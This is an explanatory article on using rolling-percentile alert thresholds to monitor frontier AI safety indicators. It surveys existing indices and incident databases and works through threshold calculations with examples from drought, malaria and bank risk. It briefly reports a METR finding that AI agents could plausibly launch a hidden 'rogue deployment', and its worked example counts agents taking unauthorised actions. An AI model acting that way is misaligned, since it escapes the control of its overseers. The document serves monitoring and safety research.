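# Percentile-based early-warning thresholds for frontier AI safety indicators

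## Frontier AI safety indicators and the histories they provide

A percentile-based early-warning threshold raises an alert when a quantity is high compared with its own recent past. The method comes from finance, epidemiology and climate monitoring. Its use in artificial intelligence is still mostly at the proposal stage.

Suppose a company runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and each month measures how often they take actions no one authorised. For twenty months the rate is between 2 and 6 unauthorised actions per 100,000 agent runs. The next month it is 7, higher than in any of the previous twenty, so the rule triggers an alert and someone looks for the cause. The company can use this rule without first deciding what rate of unauthorised actions would be dangerous.

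Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that run on them. A safety indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly as a sign of the risk from such systems, like the monthly rate in the example. Its 95th percentile, or 0.95 quantile, is the value below which 95% of the readings fall. The rule calculates this percentile from a rolling window, which is a fixed number of the most recent past readings (twenty in the example), and uses it as the threshold. A reading above the threshold is an exceedance. With several thresholds, the rule can sort readings into green, yellow, orange and red alert levels. A fixed threshold, by contrast, is a limit that someone sets in advance from a judgement about harm, and it does not change with the data.

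An alert is a false alarm if no harmful event follows it. If one does follow, the time between the alert and the event is the lead time, which has to be long enough for someone to act. Comparing a reading with past ones also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. In a stationary series, only about one reading in twenty should exceed the 95th percentile. This no longer holds after a regime shift, which is a lasting and abrupt change in the process behind the series or in the way people measure it. If the company in the example had installed a better detector in month fifteen, the window would hold fourteen readings from the old detector and six from the new one, and the 7 might reflect only the change of detector.

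Percentile-based thresholds require a history of readings. Twenty weekly readings take less than five months to collect, but twenty quarterly readings take five years and twenty annual readings take twenty years. Most published indicators of frontier AI safety are much younger than that.

### Tests, grades and forecasts

Capability measures record what a model can do that might be dangerous if it is misused or unsupervised, for example how many hacking tasks it completes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has such results from late 2023 onward. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%, and that models progressed from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. AISI plots the best result so far at each date. This curve cannot fall, so a percentile rule would flag every new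 record, even when the improvement is ordinary. The best-known capability series, METR's time horizons (the length of task that models can complete) and the Epoch Capabilities Index, also rise almost continuously, so they need the separate method described later for steadily rising indicators.

Other tests measure behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or makes statements that contradict its own beliefs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, runs a public dashboard whose Risk Index covers six tests for high-risk behaviour. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that CAIS puts all models through the same evaluations so that readers can compare them. This is useful for choosing between models, but it does not produce a history, because a ranking places each model among its contemporaries and a model can move down the table even if its behaviour stays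 the same.

Deeper investigations tend to be isolated studies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the first Frontier Risk Report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. This may well be more informative about catastrophic risk than any of the numerical indices. But it is a single observation, and most of it is a qualitative judgment, which can't be assigned a percentile.

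According to *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 AI tools for biology and marked 13 red and 15 amber. The colours express a judgement about each tool's potential for misuse, not its past readings. RAND considers the existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing a continuously updated platform with early-warning signals.

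The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, built by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, is closer to a regular indicator. It began with models from 15 developers and four domains of risk: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each domain, Concordia runs capability benchmarks, such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols or breaking into computers, and safety benchmarks, which measure, for instance, the share of harmful requests a model refuses or its resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that try to get round its safeguards). Concordia uses the results to calculate a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and combines the two sides in a Risk Index, where the main concern is a model with strong capabilities and weak safeguards.

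The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index to date had risen within a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Like AISI's curves, this measure is a running maximum and has the same drawback. Trends also differed by model family. GPT and Claude stayed low throughout, DeepSeek and Qwen rose early and then fell in three of the four domains, and Grok climbed steeply in loss of control. A single series for "the frontier" would mix these trends, and its latest value would depend on which developer had released a model most recently.

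The index has quarterly labels, but its actual publication schedule is hard to establish. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a report for the first quarter of that year. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and the newsletter's August headline was that risk indices had risen severalfold. The new version may have introduced new tests or a new scale, so the higher values should not enter the same window as the older ones until someone has ruled this out. Even with a report every quarter and no further revisions, the series would reach twenty readings only in the second quarter of 2030. Concordia can reach that number sooner by running current benchmarks on older models, since each tested release then adds a reading, although a window of releases measures something different from a window of months.

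Another group of indicators grades companies. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, outside experts grade AI developers on their safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, largely from public documents, and four of the companies did not answer the institute's survey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out seven months earlier, in December. At about two editions a year, twenty readings would take a decade, and a different panel or survey response could change a company's grade even if its practices stayed the same.

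Forecasts can be updated more often than the other indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* is a weekly dashboard on which a group of frontier AI models estimates the probability of catastrophes, including biological, cyber and AI-related ones. The institute justifies using models by arguing that the best ones now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting. The dashboard will produce twenty readings within five months, but these readings are opinions about the future. If the institute replaces one model in the group with another, the probabilities may shift although nothing has happened in the world, and a percentile rule cannot distinguish such a shift from one caused by real events.

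### What a count of incidents measures

Evidence on harms that have already occurred is thin, although such harms would seem a firmer basis for an indicator. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) relates that the second International AI Safety Report, of February 2026, found that data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks. News reports are plentiful. Volunteers submit press articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors had recorded 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that uses language models to sort news reports. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

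These totals come from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, who also set out why a rising count proves little. Three factors stand behind any raw count, and one can write them as a product:

N = E × h × p

Here N is the number of recorded incidents, E the exposure (the amount of use, such as agent runs or miles driven), h the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and p the share of those events that is recorded. If N doubles, the systems may have become twice as harmful, but it is equally possible that people used them twice as much, or that greater interest from journalists doubled the share of harmful events recorded.

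The last factor depends on a series of steps. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise AI as its cause and record it. The record then has to reach a person willing to report it, and the report has to reach the database and fit its definitions. Mengesha and colleagues expect acute, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims to pass these steps far more often than slow or diffuse harm. Reporting can also depend on a few people. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AIID had received, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 (84%), so the monthly count could drop if a handful of them changed jobs.

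Automated collection may count one incident several times, because the OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window and newspapers return to a story for months. Both databases also mix reports of single events with general articles about a pattern of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024, covering two instances of harm, and twelve for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of instances rose by a factor of thousands. Nearly all the increase in instances came from two entries, one of them about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

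Reporting delays also matter, especially for an alert. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote for comparing periods leaves out the three most recent months by default, because reports on them are still arriving. Including those months would tend to hide increases, because the monitor would compare an incomplete latest month with complete earlier ones, but excluding them loses three months of lead time.

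### Dividing by exposure

Dividing the count by exposure leaves h × p, the harm per unit of use multiplied by the share of harms that someone records. The size of p does not matter if it stays constant, because percentiles depend only on the order of the readings, and a series that captures a tenth of all harms has the same order as a complete one, apart from random variation. Dividing by exposure does not correct for drift in p.

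The framework of Mengesha and colleagues turns this into a procedure for two consecutive periods. The analyst first fixes a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what time. Then come estimates of harm and exposure, with direct measurement as the best basis, a combination of partial sources as the next best, and expert judgement after that. Where the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst abstains. The two trends together give the classification:

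| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling | Receding |
| Either trend flat or unknown | | Unclassifiable |

Self-driving cars provide the clearest of their worked cases. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, such as those in which an airbag deploys or a vehicle is towed away. Its records include 537 matching crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, 1.9 times as many, which on its own would suggest that the technology was getting worse.

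The mileage took more work. An industry association publishes an estimate of total miles about once a year, and by interpolating between these estimates Mengesha and colleagues arrived at some 57 million miles for 2024. For 2025 they started from two milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced, 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They scaled these up by Waymo's approximate share of the market and obtained about 187 million miles for the year. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4. In logarithms, the change is

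ln(1,021/537) − ln(187/57) ≈ 0.64 − 1.19 = −0.55,

which corresponds to a factor of 0.58. With exposure up and harm per mile down, the case belongs under Mitigating.

To test how sensitive this result is to errors in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave each of the four numbers a log-normal distribution. Its 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by an uncertainty factor to the estimate multiplied by that factor, which they set at 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for miles. Of the random draws from these distributions, 91% landed in Mitigating and 2.1% in Escalating. The remaining 6.9% were Unclassifiable, because a logarithmic change of less than 0.05 in either direction counts as flat. These percentages are rough because they depend on the uncertainty factors, which are rough judgements.

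The case uses two annual readings. Companies report crashes as they occur, so one could try to build a monthly series, but the monthly mileage would still be linearly interpolated between a few known points. All the month-to-month variation in the crash rate would therefore come from the crash counts. If an operator doubled its fleet in March, the interpolated mileage would not reflect the change, and an alert that month might be due only to more cars on the road.

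Their case on chatbots and self-harm is closer to frontier AI but less well supported. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. The classification is again Mitigating, but with a weight of only 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable.

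Both the exposure and the harm estimates here derive from figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reported how often successive models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues extended these figures to all chatbots and multiplied exposure by the share of undesired answers to estimate the number of harmful conversations. Dividing that number by exposure therefore returns OpenAI's own percentages of undesired answers, averaged over the year. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI's later models respond better on OpenAI's tests, but it is not an independent measurement of harm.

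Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers do not report how often they try. Two further cases, on AI-enabled cyberattacks against financial firms and on deepfake scams, were classed as Unclassifiable. The framework also compares only two periods, so it treats a sharp rise and fall within one period like any gradual change. A percentile rule could catch such a spike if monthly data existed.

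Insurers have tried to construct an incident rate for the whole field. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile travelled. Their incident index averages four series, each relative to its 2023 value where one exists: AIID entries on generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, a consolidated series from OpenAI's disclosures, and another from Anthropic's. Their usage index averages the number of users of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which has double weight. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by just over 80%.

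Trout and colleagues tested whether the result depends on any one source. With any single series left out, the 2025 ratio is between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. With any two left out, the ratio still falls in 35 of 36 versions. It rises sharply in the version whose incident index contains only the two companies' disclosures, which they attribute partly to missing data for 2023.

The downward direction therefore seems fairly robust, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the denominator. Business spending grew 25-fold, and AIID incidents per unit of spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. In the only comparison that takes both figures from one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. Trout and colleagues say that three annual points are too few to establish a statistically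 significant trend. Estimating a value that only one reading in twenty exceeds requires considerably more data than estimating a trend.

### Rates from developers' own monitoring

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by monitoring their own traffic. A company that does this knows how many agent runs or conversations took place and in how many its detectors found a violation, so it can measure harm and exposure from the same records as often as it likes. OpenAI's monitoring system, covered later in the discussion of live traffic, works this way. The public, however, mostly sees periodic totals, and the work of Trout and colleagues gives an idea of the state of these totals.

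OpenAI's moderation figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act begin in 2024. Trout and colleagues excluded OpenAI's bulk withdrawal of shared ChatGPT links after a policy change, because it made up over 80% of the measures the company took on its own initiative that year. Anthropic's count of banned accounts has no value for 2023, and Trout and colleagues filled part of 2024 by projecting backwards. Both companies also find more violations when they invest more in detection, and their totals include harm they prevented as well as harm that occurred. An increase in bans may therefore reflect better detection or prevention rather than more harm.

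New laws are unlikely to fill the gap soon. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to consolidate the reports or publish them. California's frontier AI law and a similar New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure. Regulators may eventually have usable data series that outside analysts cannot check.

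### Which series are long enough

The table lists the indicators by length of history. For the incident databases and crash reports, the number of readings is the number of months for which an analyst could compute a count from the published records.

| Indicator and publisher | First reading | Frequency | Comparable readings | Publicly available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle crashes, NHTSA | 2021 | Continuous | More than 50 monthly counts; two annual rates per mile | Yes |
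| Generative and frontier AI incidents, AIID | 2023 or earlier | Continuous | 36 monthly counts for 2023–2025 | Yes |
| Incidents and hazards, OECD | 2024 or earlier | Continuous | 24 monthly counts for 2024–2025 | Yes, but without bulk download |
| Capability tests, AISI | Late 2023 | With new models | One per tested model; charts show the best so far | Summary results |
| Incident-to-usage ratio, Trout and colleagues | 2023 | Annual | 3 | Yes |
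| Moderation reports, OpenAI | 2024 | Annual totals | 2 | Yes |
| Banned accounts, Anthropic | 2024, partly estimated | Annual totals | 2 | Yes |
| Risk Index, Concordia AI | Third quarter of 2025 | Nominally quarterly | 2 reports, then a new version | Yes |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | December 2025 or earlier | About twice a year | 2 since December 2025 | Yes |
| Frontier Risk Report, METR | 2026 | One so far | 1 | Report only |
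| Index of biological AI tools, RAND | One assessment | Continuous updates planned | 1 | Summaries planned |
| Catastrophe forecasts, Forecasting Research Institute | By September 2026 | Weekly | A few | Yes |

Only the crash reports and the two incident databases already have enough regular readings to fill a window of twenty. The crash reports concern a technology outside frontier AI, and the databases supply raw counts that reflect harm, use and reporting together. A percentile of such a count can show that an unusual number of reports arrived in a given month, but showing that AI systems had become more harmful would also require a monthly measure of exposure, which nobody publishes for frontier AI as a whole. The series that do adjust for exposure have two or three annual values. The weekly forecast series will be long enough within months, but they record models' predictions rather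 than observed events. Developers' own logs are the best prospect for measuring the rate of actual misconduct per agent run. Five months of weekly readings would suffice, provided that neither the agents nor the detectors changed much during that time.

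## How a percentile of past readings becomes an alert level

A developer with a log of its agents' misconduct still has to decide which months deserve an alert, and a few small technical choices affect the answer. The following invented series gives a monthly rate of unauthorised actions per 10,000 agent runs over twenty months, oldest first:

2, 3, 3, 4, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6, 4, 5, 3, 4, 7, 5, 4, 6, 5, 8, 6

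Let yellow start at the 80th percentile, orange at the 90th and red at the 95th. The procedure then has seven steps:

1. Orient the indicator so that higher is worse. A rate of unauthorised actions needs no change. If the indicator is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, use the share it answers instead.
2. Choose the window of past readings, here the last twenty months.
3. Leave the new reading out of the window.
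4. Sort the readings in the window from lowest to highest.
5. Calculate the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles.
6. Give the new reading the highest level whose threshold it exceeds, or green if it exceeds none.
7. Apply a rule for when the official level changes, so that it does not jump back and forth.

### Calculating the thresholds

In ascending order, the twenty readings are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8. Nineteen of them must lie below the 95th percentile. The nineteenth is 7 and the twentieth is 8, so the 95th percentile can be any number above 7 and up to 8.

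Software usually calculates a position in the sorted list and, if it falls between two readings, interpolates linearly between them. For n readings and a percentile written as a fraction p, one common convention puts the position at (n − 1)p + 1 and another puts it at (n + 1)p. Microsoft Excel calls the first PERCENTILE.INC (inclusive) and the second PERCENTILE.EXC (exclusive). For the red threshold, the inclusive position is 19 × 0.95 + 1 = 19.05. This is 5% of the way from the nineteenth reading to the twentieth, so the threshold is 7.05. The exclusive position is 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, so the threshold is 7.95.

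| Level | Percentile | Inclusive position | Inclusive threshold | Exclusive position | Exclusive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 80th | 16.2 | 6 | 16.8 | 6 |
| Orange | 90th | 18.1 | 6.1 | 18.9 | 6.9 |
| Red | 95th | 19.05 | 7.05 | 19.95 | 7.95 |

Suppose the agents take 15 unauthorised actions in 20,000 runs the next month, a rate of 7.5 per 10,000. The month is red under the inclusive convention and orange under the exclusive one. Either convention is acceptable, but a developer that has not fixed one in advance can choose the milder colour after seeing the reading, so the published rule should state the convention.

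The difference between the two thresholds grows with the gap between the highest readings. If the 8 in the series had been an 80, the inclusive red threshold would be 10.65 and the exclusive one 76.35, so a new reading of 40 would be red under the inclusive convention and orange under the exclusive one. Lower percentiles are much less sensitive to such outliers. The 80th percentile would still be 6 under either convention, although the mean would rise from 4.45 to 8.05. *Early detection of malaria foci for targeted interventions in endemic southern Zambia* lists as an advantage of setting malaria thresholds at the 75th percentile that epidemic years in the record do not skew them.

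Some programs take the reading at position n × p, rounded up, instead of interpolating. The thresholds would then be the sixteenth, eighteenth and nineteenth readings, which are 6, 6 and 7. Yellow and orange would start at the same value, so no month could be yellow. Ties cause a problem even with interpolation. A new reading of exactly 6 is green if it has to exceed the yellow threshold and yellow if it only has to reach it, and the rate was exactly 6 in three of the twenty months.

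Health workers who monitor malaria use a version of the inclusive convention that needs no calculation. OppiaMobile's training page *Epidemic monitoring charts using 'second largest number' method* sets the limit for each week at the second-largest number of cases recorded in that week over five past years. For week 51 the five counts are 26, 40, 34, 32 and 39, so the limit is 39. This is the 75th percentile by the inclusive convention, because (5 − 1) × 0.75 + 1 = 4 and the fourth of five sorted numbers is the second largest. The exclusive convention gives position 4.5 and a limit of 39.5. For week 52, with counts of 23, 35, 10, 27 and 25, the inclusive limit is 27 and the exclusive limit is 31.

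Step 3, leaving out the new reading, also affects the colour. If the developer added the 7.5 to the window before calculating, there would be 21 readings and the inclusive red threshold would be exactly 7.5, so the reading would not exceed it and would be only orange. Including a high reading raises the threshold it has to exceed, so the window should end with the reading before it. *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring* (Zhong and Wu, 2026) does this in a system that forecasts losses on exchange-traded funds. Each day the system scores the uncertainty of its own forecast and labels the uncertainty "elevated" if the score exceeds the 90th percentile of that fund's previous 252 scores.

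### Choosing the window

If the developer used only the last ten months, the inclusive thresholds for orange and red would be 7.1 and 7.55. The reading of 7.5 would then be orange, because the second half of the series has higher rates than the first. Lengthening the window makes the thresholds steadier, but they reflect current conditions less closely and respond later. Yu, Härdle and colleagues (2020), in *An AI approach to measuring financial risk*, measured this delay for an index of US financial stress. They estimated the index from the previous 63 trading days and again from the previous 126. The longer window gave a smoother curve that lagged the other by at least 22 trading days.

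After the month at 7.5, a rolling window drops its oldest reading, a 2, and adds the 7.5, which raises the inclusive red threshold from 7.05 to 7.525. If the rate is 7.5 again the next month, that month is orange instead of red. The agents behave as badly as before, but the alert level falls because the first bad month is now part of the comparison.

An expanding window keeps every reading since the start. Old readings hold the threshold down for longer, so the rule is slower to treat a new level as normal. In a window of 20 readings, two at a new high lift the inclusive 95th percentile to that high, while in a window of 100 it takes six. An expanding window also retains readings from models that the developer may have retired years ago. *Analysing trends and forecasting malaria epidemics in Madagascar* describes a surveillance system that uses an expanding window, comparing each week's cases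 with the 90th percentile of all weekly counts ever recorded at the same site.

The Madagascar rule does not adjust for season, so an ordinary rainy-season peak can exceed its threshold. The method in the training page avoids this by comparing each week only with the same week of earlier years. The drawback is a very small window. Five years of weekly data contain 260 readings, but only five for any given week.

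A developer can also fix the window for a while, for example by recalculating the thresholds only every six months. Two bad months in a row then receive the same colour, but each update may change the thresholds by a large amount.

A percentile across models, like the ranking on CAIS's dashboard, compares a model with its contemporaries instead of its own past. Suppose five models have rates of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and a year later all five rates have doubled. The models' percentiles stay the same because their ranks haven't changed, while a comparison over time would probably raise an alert for each model. Ranking across models therefore cannot show whether the field as a whole is becoming more dangerous. It does help to decide which model to examine first, and it is available on the day of a model's release, when the model has no history.

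### Rules for entering and leaving a level

When readings stay close to a threshold, the level can change every month for no good reason. Suppose the developer keeps the inclusive thresholds of 6, 6.1 and 7.05 for half a year, and the next five rates are 7.2, 6.9, 7.1, 6.8 and 7.3. The level goes from red to orange and back twice, although the rates differ by no more than 0.5 per 10,000 runs.

One cure is to set the threshold for leaving a level lower than the threshold for entering it. The developer could, for instance, declare red above 7.05 and end it only when the rate falls to 6.1 or below. Another is to require two readings in a row above a threshold before raising the level. If the level was green before the first of the five months, the results are as follows:

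| Month | Rate | No extra rule | Lower exit threshold for red | Two readings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | Red | Red | Green |
| 2 | 6.9 | Orange | Red | Orange |
| 3 | 7.1 | Red | Red | Orange |
| 4 | 6.8 | Orange | Red | Orange |
| 5 | 7.3 | Red | Red | Orange |

Both rules stop the flicker, but a lower exit threshold keeps the developer at red for all five months, while requiring two readings prevents red altogether. Requiring two readings also delays every alert by one reading, which is a month with monthly data, and ignores a spike that lasts only one month. For agent misconduct, it seems better to raise the level at once and require two low readings before lowering it, because a single bad month may include a serious incident.

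Epidemiologists usually wait for confirmation before issuing an alert, which adds only a short delay because their data are weekly. In *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection* (2004), Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues tested alert rules on about ten years of weekly malaria counts from health facilities in ten Ethiopian districts. They required two consecutive weeks above the threshold for an alert, whereas the Madagascar system requires three. They ignored any further alerts within six months, assuming that health workers would have responded to the first.

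Requiring consecutive readings above a threshold can prevent an alert. *Evaluation of malaria outbreak detection methods, Uganda, 2022* (Zalwango, Zalwango and colleagues, 2024) compared several thresholds in 16 districts. In Yumbe, a district with high transmission, cases exceeded the 75th percentile in 31 weeks of 2022 but exceeded the mean plus two standard deviations in only two. Those two weeks were not consecutive, so by the second method Yumbe had no outbreak that year.

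*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) makes a related proposal for AI systems, in which providers continuously measure properties such as accuracy and robustness and convert the measurements into a few "trustworthiness levels". In one example, a system has the highest level as long as its accuracy is above 0.9. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer such steps to a smooth scale, on which small fluctuations near a transition point could lead to repeated reassessments. Steps keep the level constant while accuracy varies between, say, 0.92 and 0.95. But a system that varies between 0.89 and 0.91 would still change level repeatedly, so the scheme also needs an entry or exit rule.

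### Droughts, epidemics and trading losses

The percentiles in the invented example correspond to three categories of the US Drought Monitor, a weekly map that federal agencies and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln have produced since 1999. Lower percentiles of rainfall or streamflow mean worse drought. The Monitor's *Drought Classification* puts the start of moderate drought at the 20th percentile, severe drought at the 10th, extreme drought at the 5th and exceptional drought at the 2nd. A preliminary category, "abnormally dry", starts at the 30th. If the scale is reversed so that higher means drier, moderate, severe and extreme drought start at the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles.

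*Drought Defined*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, gives the record behind these drought percentiles as 100 years, far longer than any in AI. With 100 annual values, finding the percentiles takes little more than counting. In an example using rainfall at one location, the National Drought Mitigation Center classes the two driest years as exceptional drought and the next three as extreme drought.

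The people who draw the map do not rely on the percentiles alone. They take two-week turns, start from the previous week's map, and weigh several indicators against each other and against reports from local experts. In western states they give more weight to the winter snowpack, because water supplies there depend on it. The monitor is therefore a precedent for using percentiles to put different measurements on a common scale while people make the final decision. The resulting map helps determine which farmers and ranchers are eligible for federal disaster aid.

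Malaria programmes use a lower cut-off and a shorter record. The World Health Organization recommends the 75th percentile of the past five years as one of several methods for areas with medium or high transmission, and Uganda's national plan applies it to all districts. In the first half of 2022, more than half of Uganda's districts were in outbreak mode for at least ten weeks by this threshold. The national programme could not respond everywhere, so it concentrated on the districts with the most severe cases and deaths. As Zalwango and colleagues note, confirmed cases had been rising since 2019, and thresholds based on 2017–2021 data were bound to flag part of that rise. A higher percentile would have reduced the number of outbreak weeks somewhat. In Yumbe, the 85th percentile gave 21 outbreak weeks instead of 31.

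Teklehaimanot and colleagues used Ethiopian data to compare the benefits and drawbacks of different cut-offs. For each one, they calculated the number of alerts per year and the share of excess cases that occurred in the eight weeks starting two weeks after an alert, when control measures could have taken effect.

| Percentile | Alerts per district and year | Share of excess cases potentially preventable |
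|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.46 | 25.9% |
| 90th | 0.53 | 27.8% |
| 85th | 0.72 | 31.9% |
| 80th | 0.79 | 32.6% |
| 75th | 0.90 | 31.2% |
| 70th | 0.97 | 29.7% |

Lowering the threshold below the 80th percentile produced more alerts but no added benefit. This is probably because the system pauses for six months after each alert, so an early alert over a small rise can block a later, more useful one. The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because each year's threshold was based on all the other years in the data, including later ones that a working system would not have.

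Percentiles can also define a graded response, as with the colours in the invented example. *Setting Dengue Fever Epidemic Thresholds Between 2016 and 2021*, a study of the Central health region of Burkina Faso, uses five years of monthly rates. Health authorities go on alert when the current rate passes the median and intervene when it passes the third quartile. Half of all past readings lie above the median, so this alert makes sense only if responding to it takes few resources.

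In finance, value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a set of trading positions should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1% on a given day. Many banks calculate it by historical simulation. They apply each day's changes in prices and interest rates from a past period to their current positions, then sort the resulting gains and losses. The 1% quantile is the VaR. With 250 trading days, the inclusive convention places it between the third- and fourth-worst results. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks, most of which used this method. The past periods the banks used ranged from one to five years and averaged about three.

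Historical simulation compares today's result with the results the bank's present positions would have produced in the past, because its actual past results came from different positions. An AI developer could similarly store tasks from past months and run the current agent on them, which would give even an agent released yesterday a history. The tasks would have to be realistic, and the agent would need a test environment where its mistakes did no damage.

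Regulators have written such choices into law. An older European rule, *Use of Internal Models to Calculate Capital Requirements (2011)*, requires the 99th percentile, at least one year of history, and monthly data updates, but allows a shorter history after a sharp rise in volatility. The current international standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the 97.5th percentile. This change addresses a limitation that alert levels share, which is that a percentile threshold shows whether a reading is above it but not how far above. In the invented series, rates of 9 and 90 would both be red.

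Banks calculate different values at risk (VaR) even under the same rules. The European Banking Authority (EBA) regularly asks banks to calculate VaR for the same hypothetical portfolios. In the 2020 exercise, 72% of the 54 banks used historical simulation, according to *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*. EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and measures their disagreement by (Q3 − Q1)/(Q3 + Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the banks' answers. The average for VaR was 14%, which means that a bank at the third quartile reports a VaR about a third higher than a bank at the first quartile for the same portfolio. The disagreement is smaller among banks that use only historical simulation, but it remains, partly because some banks use absolute price changes and others use relative ones.

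The EBA exercise is also a precedent for comparison across models. Supervisors receive a list of banks whose results are outliers among their peers. They use it only to decide which banks to examine, because an outlier may be right and its peers wrong.

The table summarises the rules that use percentiles. For comparison, all cut-offs are on a scale on which higher is worse.

| System | Readings in the comparison | Cut-offs | Length of record |
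|---|---|---|---|
| US Drought Monitor | Past values of each indicator | 70th, 80th, 90th, 95th, 98th | 100 years |
| Malaria, Uganda | Same week of past years | 75th | 5 years |
| Malaria, Madagascar | All past weeks at the site | 90th | Whole series |
| Dengue, Burkina Faso | Monthly rates of past years | 50th, 75th | 5 years |
| VaR, five US banks | Past market changes applied to present positions | 99th | 1 to 5 years |
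| Forecast uncertainty, Zhong and Wu | Previous daily scores | 90th | 252 trading days |

### Colours that do not come from percentiles

The Financial Risk Meter, an index developed by Yu and colleagues, does not belong in the table because their worked example shows that its colour thresholds are percentages of the highest past value, not percentiles. For each of the 100 largest US financial companies, the index takes a parameter from a statistical model of the company's share returns that tends to be high in crises, and it averages the 100 values. The level is green below 20% of the maximum, blue from 20% to 40%, yellow from 40% to 60%, orange from 60% to 80% and red above 80%. In the example, the index was at 0.013 on 23 September 2016 and its maximum, from December 2008, was 0.075. The ratio is 17.3%, so the day was green.

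A share of the maximum can give very different results from a percentile. In the invented series the maximum is 8, so a month at 4 would be at 50% and therefore yellow, although 4 is the median. If the maximum had been 80, the reading of 7.5 would be at 9% and green. One extreme event sets the scale for every later reading until a larger one occurs. This may be acceptable for comparing the present with the worst crisis on record, but it makes the colours a poor guide to whether a reading is unusual.

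In Zhong and Wu's fund-monitoring system, only the "elevated" label depends on a rolling 90th percentile. The green, orange and red alerts use cut-offs that Zhong and Wu fixed in advance, such as red for an uncertainty score above 0.66. The system applied the "elevated" label on 662 of 4,501 occasions (14.7%), although a 90th percentile should mark about 10% of the readings in a stationary series.

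None of the frontier AI indicators in the previous section has published alert levels based on a rolling percentile, though developers may use such alerts internally. Ferrario and Hatherley propose their framework for AI systems in general, with a medical example, and the provider sets the cut-offs for its levels in advance. They acknowledge that fixed thresholds are often inadequate when conditions change and describe thresholds that adapt to context and time as an open area of research.

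## What few readings do to a percentile threshold

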